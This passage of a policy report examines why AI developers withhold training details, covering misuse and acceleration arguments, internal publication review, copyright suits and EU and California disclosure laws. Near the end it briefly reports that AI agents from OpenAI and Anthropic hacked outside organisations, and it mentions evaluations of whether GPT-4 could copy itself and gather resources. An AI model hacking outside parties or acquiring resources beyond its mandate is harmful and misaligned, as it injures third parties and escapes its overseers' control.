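It is hard to see how someone could misuse a model's parameter count or training compute. At most, these figures are what Bostrom calls an "idea hazard", a general idea that is enough to guide a well-prepared developer, because they show what scale is sufficient. A government deciding whether to fund its own model might find that useful. But Bostrom also points out that merely demonstrating that something is possible can encourage others to replicate it, and OpenAI gave that demonstration when it released GPT-4.

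Developers who publish often argue that someone else would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good answer when publication by others is only a prediction, but it doesn't help a company justify withholding something rivals have already published, such as the general design of a mixture-of-experts model.

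### The acceleration argument

This argument doesn't need any attackers:

1. A published training detail lets other developers build stronger models sooner.
2. Researchers need time to learn how to control very strong models before anyone builds them.
3. Publication speeds up work on capabilities more than it speeds up that safety research.
4. So publication makes it more likely that someone will build a model that nobody can control.

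The cost of training doesn't weaken this argument, because the companies that could use the detail are the few that can afford the chips.

The main source is Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. It covers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and reaches different conclusions about each. Bostrom expected more openness about science and code to speed up AI development only modestly, and worried more that it would make the race closer, because competitors with the same algorithms differ mainly in their chips and data. If making a working AI system safe takes another six months, a developer with a one-year lead can do the work and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead has to skip it or let a less careful competitor overtake. The same problem arises if a safety measure makes the system slower or less capable.

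Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. Outsiders can correct a developer's wishful thinking, which matters more for safety than for performance because tests expose poor performance sooner. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't spill over too much into other areas. He also suggested that a project might publish its science while advanced AI is far off and stop when advanced AI is close, though such a project could no longer credibly promise to share the results.

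Anthropic adopted a policy along these lines. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which it published six days before GPT-4 came out, said that the company generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Anthropic counted work on more efficient language models and better reinforcement learning algorithms as capabilities research. It did publish methods for making models honest and harmless, and studies of whether they worked, though it acknowledged that some of this work was commercially valuable.

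In the system card that accompanies the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI described "acceleration risk", its concern that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. It hired forecasters with good track records to predict how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, as would publicising the model more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI lists timing, publicity and the method of commercialisation as examples of what the forecasters considered. It does not mention publishing training details, so the card contains no evidence on how much omitting them reduced acceleration.

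The case for withholding is again strongest for training methods. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's published architecture, which shows how much time a full description can save a competitor. The case is weaker for the data mixture, since a rival who knows each source's share still has to collect and clean the text.

Disclosing training compute could help or harm safety. A published total may prompt competitors to raise their budgets, but it also lets governments and the public see how fast developers are scaling up. Bostrom thought that openness about capabilities and expected progress would help society prepare, but noted that in some models of the race it makes the competition worse. The safety argument for withholding parameter counts has almost no force today, because the number is of little use to a competent laboratory.

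Even when developers keep methods secret, they may gain only a few months, as happened with o1. That time improves safety only if the leading developer uses it for safety work it would otherwise have skipped.

### The critics and the replies

On the day of the GPT-4 launch, Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, a company that makes maps of large datasets, complained on Twitter that OpenAI was disclosing nothing about its training set. Schmidt (2023), in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, added that it was hard to believe competition and safety were the only reasons, since hiding the data also makes it harder to sue. Artists had recently sued Stability AI, which had trained its image generator on a public dataset. Vice explained that people could look through that dataset for their own pictures. Sutskever's reply to The Verge, that training data is technology, repeated the competitive reason and did not rule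 out a legal one.

Schmidt also complained about bias. OpenAI had used Reddit votes to choose web pages for GPT-3, so pages popular on a partisan forum such as r/the_donald could have influenced what the model learned, and no outsider could check whether OpenAI had removed them.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, went further, arguing that the secrecy was itself unsafe. She said OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, carbon footprint, architecture or training method. She mocked the company for spending a page and a half on whether GPT-4 might act on long-term plans, and Gizmodo quoted her accusing it of "willfully ignoring the most basic risk mitigation strategies". Bender had co-written a 2018 proposal for documenting language datasets, arguing that people can't anticipate a system's biases without knowing what it was trained on. If documentation is a safety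 measure, a company that withholds it for safety reasons needs to explain what greater danger this avoids.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* offers a partial reply, because OpenAI measured the model's behaviour directly. GPT-4 produced toxic text in 0.73% of cases on a standard test, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5, and was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content. OpenAI also said it was committed to independent auditing. The test results matter to users whatever the data contained. But testers find only what they look for, and a description of the data would help them decide where to look. It would help them much less in assessing the risk that Bender mocked, because a list of web sources doesn't show whether a model can make and carry out long plans.

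A company that hides its training compute also has to hide its carbon emissions, the subject of Bender's complaint, even though the emissions figure doesn't itself explain how to build the model. Meta's report on Llama 2 gives 539 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 3.3 million chip-hours. A reader who had only the tonnage could divide it by the emissions per unit of electricity and the power of each chip, and get roughly the same number of chip-hours.

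David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in a 2023 paper and a 2024 article in *Nature* that companies on the other side of the debate, such as Meta, use the word "open" loosely and benefit from it, because outsiders improve their software for free and the label helps them in debates over regulation. They also argued that even a fully open model leaves power with the few companies that own the chips, data and cloud platforms. If they are right, the misuse argument is weaker, because a recipe is of little use without those resources, but publishing recipes is also less likely to loosen the large companies' hold on AI. Zuckerberg argued in his July 2024 defence of Llama that open models do spread power more widely. DeepSeek's rise supports this to some extent, although DeepSeek had thousands of chips and was hardly a small outsider.

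Later critics have turned to the companies' safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised the framework it uses to judge dangerous capabilities, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, told Fortune (2025) that the company was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone", and that competition really governed its decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called it a race to the bottom. Under the framework, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This dispute is not about training details, but OpenAI's written policy does let competitors' behaviour influence its safety decisions.

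Anthropic has faced a similar objection. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's essay *Core views on AI safety*, Andy Matuschak found no discussion of incentives in the essay, although founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". Anthropic acknowledges in the essay that safety research on large models could speed up dangerous technology, and it argues that such research needs models near the frontier. This explains why Anthropic builds those models, but not what would stop commercial pressure from determining which results it keeps secret.

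### What each motive predicts

If a company withholds details for safety, it should be willing to publish those that can't do harm, including old ones, and to show the rest to auditors in confidence. If its motive is profit, it should stay silent in public and have little interest in telling auditors either. These predictions are rough, since a purely commercial company might share secrets under a confidentiality agreement if it would lose little by doing so, and a safety-minded one might never get round to publishing old numbers.

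GPT-4's size is the simplest case to check. OpenAI appears never to have stated it officially, even after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a March 2024 speech that OpenAI's latest model had 1.8 trillion parameters, the figure SemiAnalysis had reported. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, when much stronger models were available to anyone.

Four months later OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models with downloadable weights. The larger has about 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, and is much better at mathematics and programming than GPT-4 was. Anyone could count the weights, so OpenAI could not have hidden the model's size, but it also chose to publish the training time, 2.1 million chip-hours. If it is safe to publish the weights and chip-hours of a stronger model, neither the misuse argument nor the acceleration argument can justify keeping GPT-4's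 parameter count secret.

The commercial motive doesn't fully explain this silence either. In 2023 the model's size would have helped rivals estimate OpenAI's costs, but it is of little use to them now. OpenAI probably still withholds it partly out of habit and partly to avoid setting a precedent, because if it published the size of one old model, people would ask about the next.

Developers have a better record of sharing information with auditors, and it has improved. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that the testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version. There is also no sign that OpenAI briefed the outside advisers it had promised to consult. In August 2024 both OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute access to new models before release.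 A year later OpenAI gave METR, the evaluator that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's testing team, some confidential information about how it had trained GPT-5. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's review in 2026, so METR has also seen material about Anthropic's models that the public has not. This kind of sharing is what we would expect if developers withheld details for safety, though outsiders can't tell how much the evaluators learn about training.

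Developers also publish a lot about safety methods, as the Charter said OpenAI would. OpenAI published one of the rubrics it used to train GPT-4's refusals, which would be more useful to someone trying to get around those refusals than the model's number of layers. But this doesn't settle whether the safety reason hides a commercial one, because publishing safety methods does a company little commercial harm and improves its reputation.

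The critics' charge is therefore well supported for GPT-4's parameter count and hardware, because the safety case for withholding them was weak from the start and OpenAI never revisited the decision. The charge is weaker for the data mixture, where legal risk explains the omission better than either of OpenAI's stated reasons. It is unproven for training methods, since a company that sincerely believed the acceleration argument would withhold them too.

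### Why acceleration and self-interest are hard to separate

Bostrom distinguishes an "enemy hazard", in which information strengthens someone who may attack us, from a "competitiveness hazard", in which it strengthens a competitor. In the misuse argument, the dangerous people are usually not the company's competitors. OpenAI gains little commercially by keeping a secret from a terrorist group, which is not competing for its customers. In the acceleration argument, the laboratories that would speed up AI development if they had Anthropic's methods are also the ones that would take its customers. Withholding the methods both slows them down and protects Anthropic's lead, whichever of these Anthropic cares about.

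Sincerity doesn't solve the problem. Staff at several leading companies may each honestly believe that they are more careful than their rivals and that the world is safer if their own company stays ahead, but they can't all be right.

Restraint that costs a company money is better evidence of a safety motive. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It says it chose to use the model for safety research and began to release it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and won the market that Anthropic might have entered first. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and gave acceleration risk as one of the reasons. It left out the training details at almost no cost, but it did not wait the further six months that its forecasters thought would help, a delay that would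 have cost it revenue.

OpenAI has since put more weight on releasing models. An index.vn comparison of its 2018 Charter with its 2026 principles quotes the company as saying that society "needs to contend with each successive level" of AI capability. This is a serious argument for gradual release, since people can't prepare for systems they have never seen. But each release also speeds up competitors by showing them what is possible and giving them a target. A company that accepts this can't easily object to the small amount of acceleration that disclosing a parameter count would add. When OpenAI published a loss curve in late 2026, it gave a safety argument for disclosure.

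A rule that applied to every developer would remove part of the ambiguity, because no company would put itself at a disadvantage by complying. Anthropic's 2026 proposal to the US Congress, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require all frontier developers to publish test summaries, safety frameworks, system cards and regular risk reports. These documents mostly cover what a model can do and how dangerous it is. A similar rule could require every developer to report training details confidentially to a regulator. A company that withholds details only to avoid speeding up its rivals would have little reason to oppose it.

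## Publication review inside the companies

Large technology companies commonly review papers before staff may publish them, and their reasons for secrecy take effect at this stage. They rarely describe these reviews, but an appendix to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), a study of the company's own recommendation system, explains that four teams at Twitter had to approve each paper. The public policy team considered its likely effect on policy, and the investor relations team checked that it followed the rules on releasing information that matters to shareholders. The legal team looked for undisclosed intellectual property and unlicensed data. The communications team checked terminology and planned publicity, but its review did not include changing the findings. As far as the researchers knew, Twitter had never refused to publish a paper.

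No leading AI developer appears to have published an account as specific as this. Most of what outsiders know about review at Google, OpenAI and Meta comes from staff who spoke to reporters, usually anonymously and often after leaving.

### Google's earlier rules

Google used to say that it "generally" sought to share research so that the wider AI field would grow, a statement quoted in *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019). The same paper points out that even then, few laboratories published enough of their models, data and code for others to replicate the work easily.

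Google's standard review checked drafts for problems such as trade secrets. In 2020 the company added a second round for "sensitive topics", which three employees said began in June. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a republished Reuters report, describes the policy based on internal web pages and interviews. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on certain subjects, including face analysis, China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. The review could therefore affect which studies researchers began as well as which they published.

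Google managers also asked for changes to finished papers. One told researchers studying recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. Their draft had mentioned YouTube, which Google owns, and warned of disinformation and political polarisation. The published version instead described how such systems could promote accurate information, and left out Google's products. Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. Google let the researchers publish the finding only after they removed a passage on how it could mean that a company was breaking copyright or European privacy law.

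These disputes became public in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, left the company. Gebru had questioned an order not to publish a paper on the harms of large language models, co-written by Emily Bender, who later criticized the GPT-4 report. Gebru says Google fired her in response, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said the paper dwelt on potential harms without discussing ongoing work to address them. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics review. In February 2021, Google dismissed Mitchell, the first author of the paper that proposed model cards. That month, executives told staff they would change the review procedures before July, according to The Star's *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (2021).

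In 2020 the reviewers were mainly protecting Google's reputation and legal position. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google became more worried about helping rivals. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Dean had reversed the usual order of publication. According to *Google to increase secrecy with AI advancements* (Engström, 2023), Google would now turn a discovery into a product before publishing the paper. The PaLM 2 report, also released in May 2023, withheld the model's size.

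### A paper's route through Google DeepMind

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in April 2023. Two years later, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the Financial Times described how the combined laboratory reviewed papers. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

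One of these scientists who wanted to publish a cheaper way to train a language model would first have to persuade several colleagues that the paper was worth releasing. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) also reports that papers need multiple approvals. DeepMind had reviewed papers before the merger, but staff said the process had become more bureaucratic. Nobody has said publicly what jobs the approvers hold, or whether any one of them can block a paper alone.

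The reviewers also have to decide whether the paper is "strategic". DeepMind holds back strategic papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) for six months. The company has not publicly defined the term. Judging by examples from staff, it covers techniques that competitors could use, so a cheaper training method would almost certainly qualify. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, would surely qualify today. One current researcher told the Financial Times that it was hard to imagine Google releasing it now. Márquez points out in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that OpenAI built its models on the transformer.

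DeepSeek and Moonshot published their own versions of o1's approach about four months after OpenAI announced it. A DeepMind scientist who had made a similar discovery could wait out the six-month embargo and find that someone else had published first and taken the credit. For Google, the delay means that by the time a paper appears, it often reveals little that rivals don't already know.

DeepMind doesn't publish some papers. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these include papers with sensitive information about the Gemini models and comparisons unfavorable to Gemini. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A current employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind had worried about seeming hostile in this case. A person close to the company denied that it blocks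 papers on security flaws and said it publishes them once the other company has had a chance to fix the problem.

Competition explains only some of these decisions. A new training method could help a competitor build a better model, but the news that Gemini scored below GPT-4 would not. DeepMind protects Gemini's reputation with customers by withholding that result, which leaves them with less information about which model is better or safer.

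DeepMind told the newspaper that it remained committed to research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said the changes were meant to help researchers, who had been frustrated by spending time on work that the company later refused to release. An early decision can spare researchers that frustration, but it also means that they may drop a project before there is any paper to refuse.

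Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, later discussed the change on the record in an interview with Albergotti (2026), *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. He said there was so much commercial pressure that some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. He also said that the decline in open research was one of the things limiting the speed of AI progress, and that slower progress might be good. This is close to the acceleration argument for secrecy, but he presented the slowdown as a side effect and gave commercial pressure as the reason for sharing less.

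### Fewer papers and more departures

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. It found some evidence that output fell across the board between 2023 and 2024, and especially steeply at Google DeepMind. It suggests that DeepMind may be publishing less on purpose, and that it has also moved from pure research towards running Gemini as a product. That move would leave scientists less time to write papers even if the company did not restrict publication.

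DeepMind still publishes far more than its closest rivals. Strauss and colleagues credited each company for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors. By this count, Google and DeepMind together produced 969 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, compared with 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic include research blog posts but exclude system cards. These counts don't measure what a company left out of its papers, or whether it withheld the few papers that would help a rival most.

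Industry's share of AI papers also began to fall before DeepMind's embargo. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and finds that the share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) reports a 14% fall since 2020 in the proportion of papers with industry funding. These shares can fall simply because universities publish more, but both declines began before ChatGPT's release, which doesn't fit the idea that companies published freely until then and suddenly stopped.

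People also say the rules cause researchers to leave. A former DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is a "career killer", and ITdaily reports that some staff left directly because of the restrictions. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cited figures that the British company Zeki Data supplied in August 2026. According to these figures, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline had coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers said the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

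Zeki tracked 20,900 people at ten companies through public information, which probably misses some employees. The larger problem is that the ratio of arrivals to departures can fall without anyone becoming more likely to leave. For example, a laboratory with 2,000 researchers that loses 2% of them in a quarter (40 people) and hires 480 has a ratio of 12 to 1. If it grows to 5,000 researchers, still loses 2% (100 people) and hires only 200, the ratio is 2 to 1. Nolan's figures for Anthropic (22 to 1), OpenAI (5.7 to 1) and Meta (3 to 1) are for 2025, so they aren't directly comparable with DeepMind's latest quarter either.

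The leavers' destinations also suggest that publication rules were not the main reason people left. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, and both companies keep their training methods secret. Someone who mainly wanted to publish such methods would be unlikely to choose either, although a safety researcher might well choose Anthropic for its published work. The leavers' specialisms are somewhat more consistent with publication rules being the main reason, because DeepMind's embargo applied to generative AI, and people who worked on language models and systems that handle several kinds of data made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. However, rivals also pay the most for these specialists, which could explain the difference.

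Five current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures: large cash offers, the prospect of shares in companies about to go public, low morale, and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) adds a dispute over defence contracts and Gemini 3.5 Pro's three missed release dates. The publication rules probably also led some people to leave, since former staff say so. Estimating how many would require monthly departure rates before and after the embargo, for teams it covered and teams it didn't.

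Several people who shaped Google's rules have left or changed jobs. Dean left the company in August 2026, and Hassabis handed operational control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer. There is no public sign that DeepMind has dropped or shortened the embargo since then.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI has a written publication policy that it hasn't made public. The best evidence for it comes from Miles Brundage, who led the company's AGI Readiness team and left in October 2024. In a farewell post, he wrote that he had helped draft several versions of the policy and thought some limits were reasonable for a company, but that they had become too much for him. He found it hard to publish on everything he considered important because OpenAI's work had such a high profile and so many people reviewed it from different angles. Fortune (2024) connected his exit with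 an earlier dispute, in which Sam Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

A second dispute followed over research on how AI affects the economy. In late 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish unfavourable results. According to the excerpt in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, the report relied on four anonymous sources and linked the change to at least two departures from the economic research team, including Tom Cunningham's in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* says Cunningham wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Cunningham now works at the outside evaluator METR, according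 to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

OpenAI denied that it had pulled back and said it had only widened the team's scope. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that because the company was releasing the technology, it should build solutions to difficult problems as well as publish research on them. OpenAI has since published more on the subject. Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* describes a study by OpenAI's economists, which found that 18% of American jobs faced a relatively higher risk of elimination in the near term. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) also launched a programme for selected outside economists to work with it on particular projects. The company is therefore willing to discuss job losses, but its economists presented the 18% figure as a reply to gloomier forecasts,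 so the study doesn't test the allegation that less convenient results are harder to get through review.

Anthropic's public policy, stated in its 2023 essay on AI safety, is that it generally does not publish research that makes models more capable. The essay does not explain who applies this policy or how they treat a paper that is useful for both safety and capabilities. In an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic limits how many of its staff know about its most valuable training improvements. Employees who don't know about an improvement can't include it in a paper, so this limit keeps some details out of papers before any review.

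Anthropic's staff do not seem to have made detailed public complaints about review like those from staff at DeepMind and OpenAI. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic's review is fairer. People who joined after March 2023 could read the policy before they accepted the job, and many own shares whose value depends on the company's secrets. Few people have left Anthropic relative to the number it has hired, so reporters also have fewer former employees to call.

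Meta's research laboratory, FAIR, published freely for most of its history. In October 2025 The Information reported that Meta had begun to require an extra review before FAIR's researchers could publish outside the company, and that the change had upset some of them. Yann LeCun, who founded the laboratory, had reportedly considered resigning his post over it, and he left Meta to start a company soon afterwards. Meta has not published the rules. In a public letter that July, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced because of the risks of very capable AI. The letter was about releasing models, so it doesn't explain the stricter review of research papers.

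Staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta describe a similar tightening of publication review, though there is much less evidence for Meta. Staff at DeepMind and OpenAI also complain that their companies withhold unflattering results as well as technical secrets.

### Why a system card is different

Researchers want their papers published because their careers depend on it. They argue with reviewers, sometimes over a hundred emails, and may resign or talk to a reporter if they lose. Hardly anyone's career depends on whether a system card includes the parameter count, so an engineer who thinks it should be there gains little by fighting for it.

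Academic referees also discourage companies from omitting too much from a paper, because they can reject it if the method is too vague to check. System cards don't go through peer review, so a developer can delete the token count and release the rest, and customers will still use the model.

A paper can wait six months and then appear in full. A system card normally comes out with the model or soon after, when the details are most valuable to competitors, so the developer has to leave them out. The developer could add them later, but no routine process requires anyone to reconsider an old card, whereas researchers whose paper was delayed will ask about it as soon as the embargo ends.

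Several departments have an interest in what a technical report discloses. The GPT-4 report credits people for legal work, communications, security, pricing and product operations, as well as for training and testing the model. Each group has its own reasons to object to a detail. Product staff may worry that customers will work out the company's costs, security staff may worry that a description of the hardware will help an intruder, and lawyers may worry that naming a dataset will bring a lawsuit. One group's objection may be enough to remove a detail, in which case the groups don't have to agree on a reason. This could explain why OpenAI gave both competition and safety as its reasons in 2023 without ranking them, although the list of contributors doesn't show who asked for which omission.

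Policy staff may be gaining influence at Google. Digitimes' *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the company was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its lobbying and public policy organisation. Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and become less able to identify risks in new models. It is too early to tell whether Google's model cards will change as a result.

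None of these developers appears to publish its criteria for leaving training details out of a technical report or system card. The closest is a passage in OpenAI's safety framework, revised in April 2025, that allows the company to redact or summarise what it publishes about test results and safeguards to protect intellectual property or safety. The passage sets no threshold for either and doesn't cover training details in general. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) proposed that company researchers state in each paper what internal reviewers had changed and which teams those reviewers came from. A system card could similarly list each kind of detail removed and the reason, without revealing the detail itself.

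Without such notes, outsiders can't tell who decides when a safety team wants to publish a figure and a product team doesn't, or whether they ever disagree about this. They also don't know how many papers DeepMind has refused to publish, or how many delayed papers it eventually released.

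## Training data, copyright suits and disclosure laws

A developer that publishes a list of its data sources may help copyright holders sue it, because authors, newspapers and artists own the copyright in much of what models learn from. Publishing a model's parameter count or number of layers may help rivals, as a list of data sources may, but it doesn't give copyright holders grounds to sue. This is probably part of the reason Meta kept publishing token counts and chip-hours for its Llama models but became vaguer about their data.

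### Published data as evidence

In the United States, an author who sues an AI company for copyright infringement must first give the court a plausible reason to believe that the company copied the work. The author's lawyers can make full use of *discovery*, the stage when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, only after they have done this. Meeting that first requirement is much easier if the company has already named its training data sources.

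Two novelists, Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad, used GPT-3's data table when they sued OpenAI in June 2023. OpenAI had published the sizes of Books1 and Books2 but not where they came from. The novelists' lawyers compared those sizes with a known collection of self-published books and estimated that Books2 held about 294,000 titles. They argued that only pirate libraries such as LibGen had ever offered so many books online. Hershberger's later report that both datasets came from LibGen suggests that the lawyers were right.

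Meta's first Llama report was more explicit and named Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. The writers who sued Meta in July 2023 cited that passage in their complaint.

A longer list of sources can also increase the damages in a copyright case. An American court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each registered work that a company infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 100,000 books, the total could range from $75 million to $15 billion.

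### What discovery revealed

Three writers sued Anthropic in August 2024. In a June 2025 order, Judge William Alsup wrote that the evidence showed Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, including at least five million from LibGen. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. The data summary in the Claude 3 model card doesn't mention books.

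Alsup ruled that training on the books was *fair use*, which doesn't require the copyright owner's permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 books, and Alsup preliminarily approved the settlement in September 2025. Anthropic said it had not used the pirated copies in any model it released.

The Meta case produced better evidence of a motive for secrecy. In an internal email that later became public through the court, a product director discussed training on LibGen and listed ways to reduce the legal risk. One was to remove files clearly marked as pirated. Another read, "We would not disclose use of Libgen datasets used to train." In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on the authors' books was fair use, but added that they had made the wrong arguments and that others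 might win. A year later the 13 authors asked him for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

Developers almost never publicly give legal risk as a reason for omitting training details, so the Meta email is unusual. Outsiders usually have to infer the motive, as Schmidt did when GPT-4 came out. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the EU "may inadvertently create legal exposure" for companies by requiring them to reveal their sources.

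Legal risk explains why a company would hide the names of its sources, but not the proportions of each type of data. Meta disclosed that a quarter of Llama 3.1's training data was mathematics, which gives a novelist no grounds for a copyright suit. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish even these proportions, and competition explains that better than legal risk does.

### The EU's public summary and private file

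Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open. Developers must use a fixed template and publish the summary no later than the model's release in the EU. For models already on the market when the rule began, they have until August 2027.

In the template, developers give the size of their data in broad ranges, name the large public datasets and web crawlers they used, and state whether they used data from their customers or from other AI models. The most demanding item is a list of the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it asks for different levels of detail about different sources in order to protect trade secrets. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide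 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The other duty is to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities when they ask. It must cover the architecture, parameter count, origin of the data, training compute, training time and energy used. The authorities must keep it confidential. The Act also entitles businesses that build products on a model to some documentation, including the model's architecture and parameter count, but allows the developer to protect trade secrets. Open models are exempt from these documentation duties unless they are among the most powerful.

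The public summary requirement initially had little effect on the largest companies. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a summary by early 2026, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on August 2, 2026. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, and the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, about seven months after the company released that model. The prospect of a fine seems to have persuaded OpenAI to publish when the legal duty alone had not.

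In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, but enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, says the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Those questions were about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The AI Office does not appear to have fined anyone over a training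 summary yet.

The AI Office can verify that a company has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether a particular book was in the training data. An author who suspects copying still has to prove it in a national court.

### California's AB 2013

California passed its own training data law, AB 2013, in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians, regardless of company size, and covers systems released since January 2022. It exempts some systems for security, aviation and national defence.

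Developers have to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics it must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough for datasets that keep changing), any copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. The developer must also say when it collected the data, how it cleaned it and whether it used synthetic data. The law doesn't require developers to disclose the share of each source, so a company can comply without publishing its data mixture.

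AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. California would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices, and the state's justice department has asked for money to do so. There is no public sign that the state has brought a case.

### How specific the disclosures are

OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, dated September 2, 2026, shows how little a company can write in each box:

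| Subject | What the form asks for | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | A list of the large ones | Common Crawl, and broad categories for the rest |
| Scraped websites | The most relevant domain names | Kinds of site, such as research and patent repositories |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licensing deals with rights holders | "Other", with a note about "broad partnerships" |
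| Other private data | Names if publicly known, otherwise a description | Data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Synthetic data | The publicly available models that produced it | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 |

OpenAI was most precise about the synthetic data its own models generated, which no outside author owns. It named no websites, although the form asks for domain names. A newspaper checking whether OpenAI had scraped its articles would learn only that the company had collected "general-interest content".

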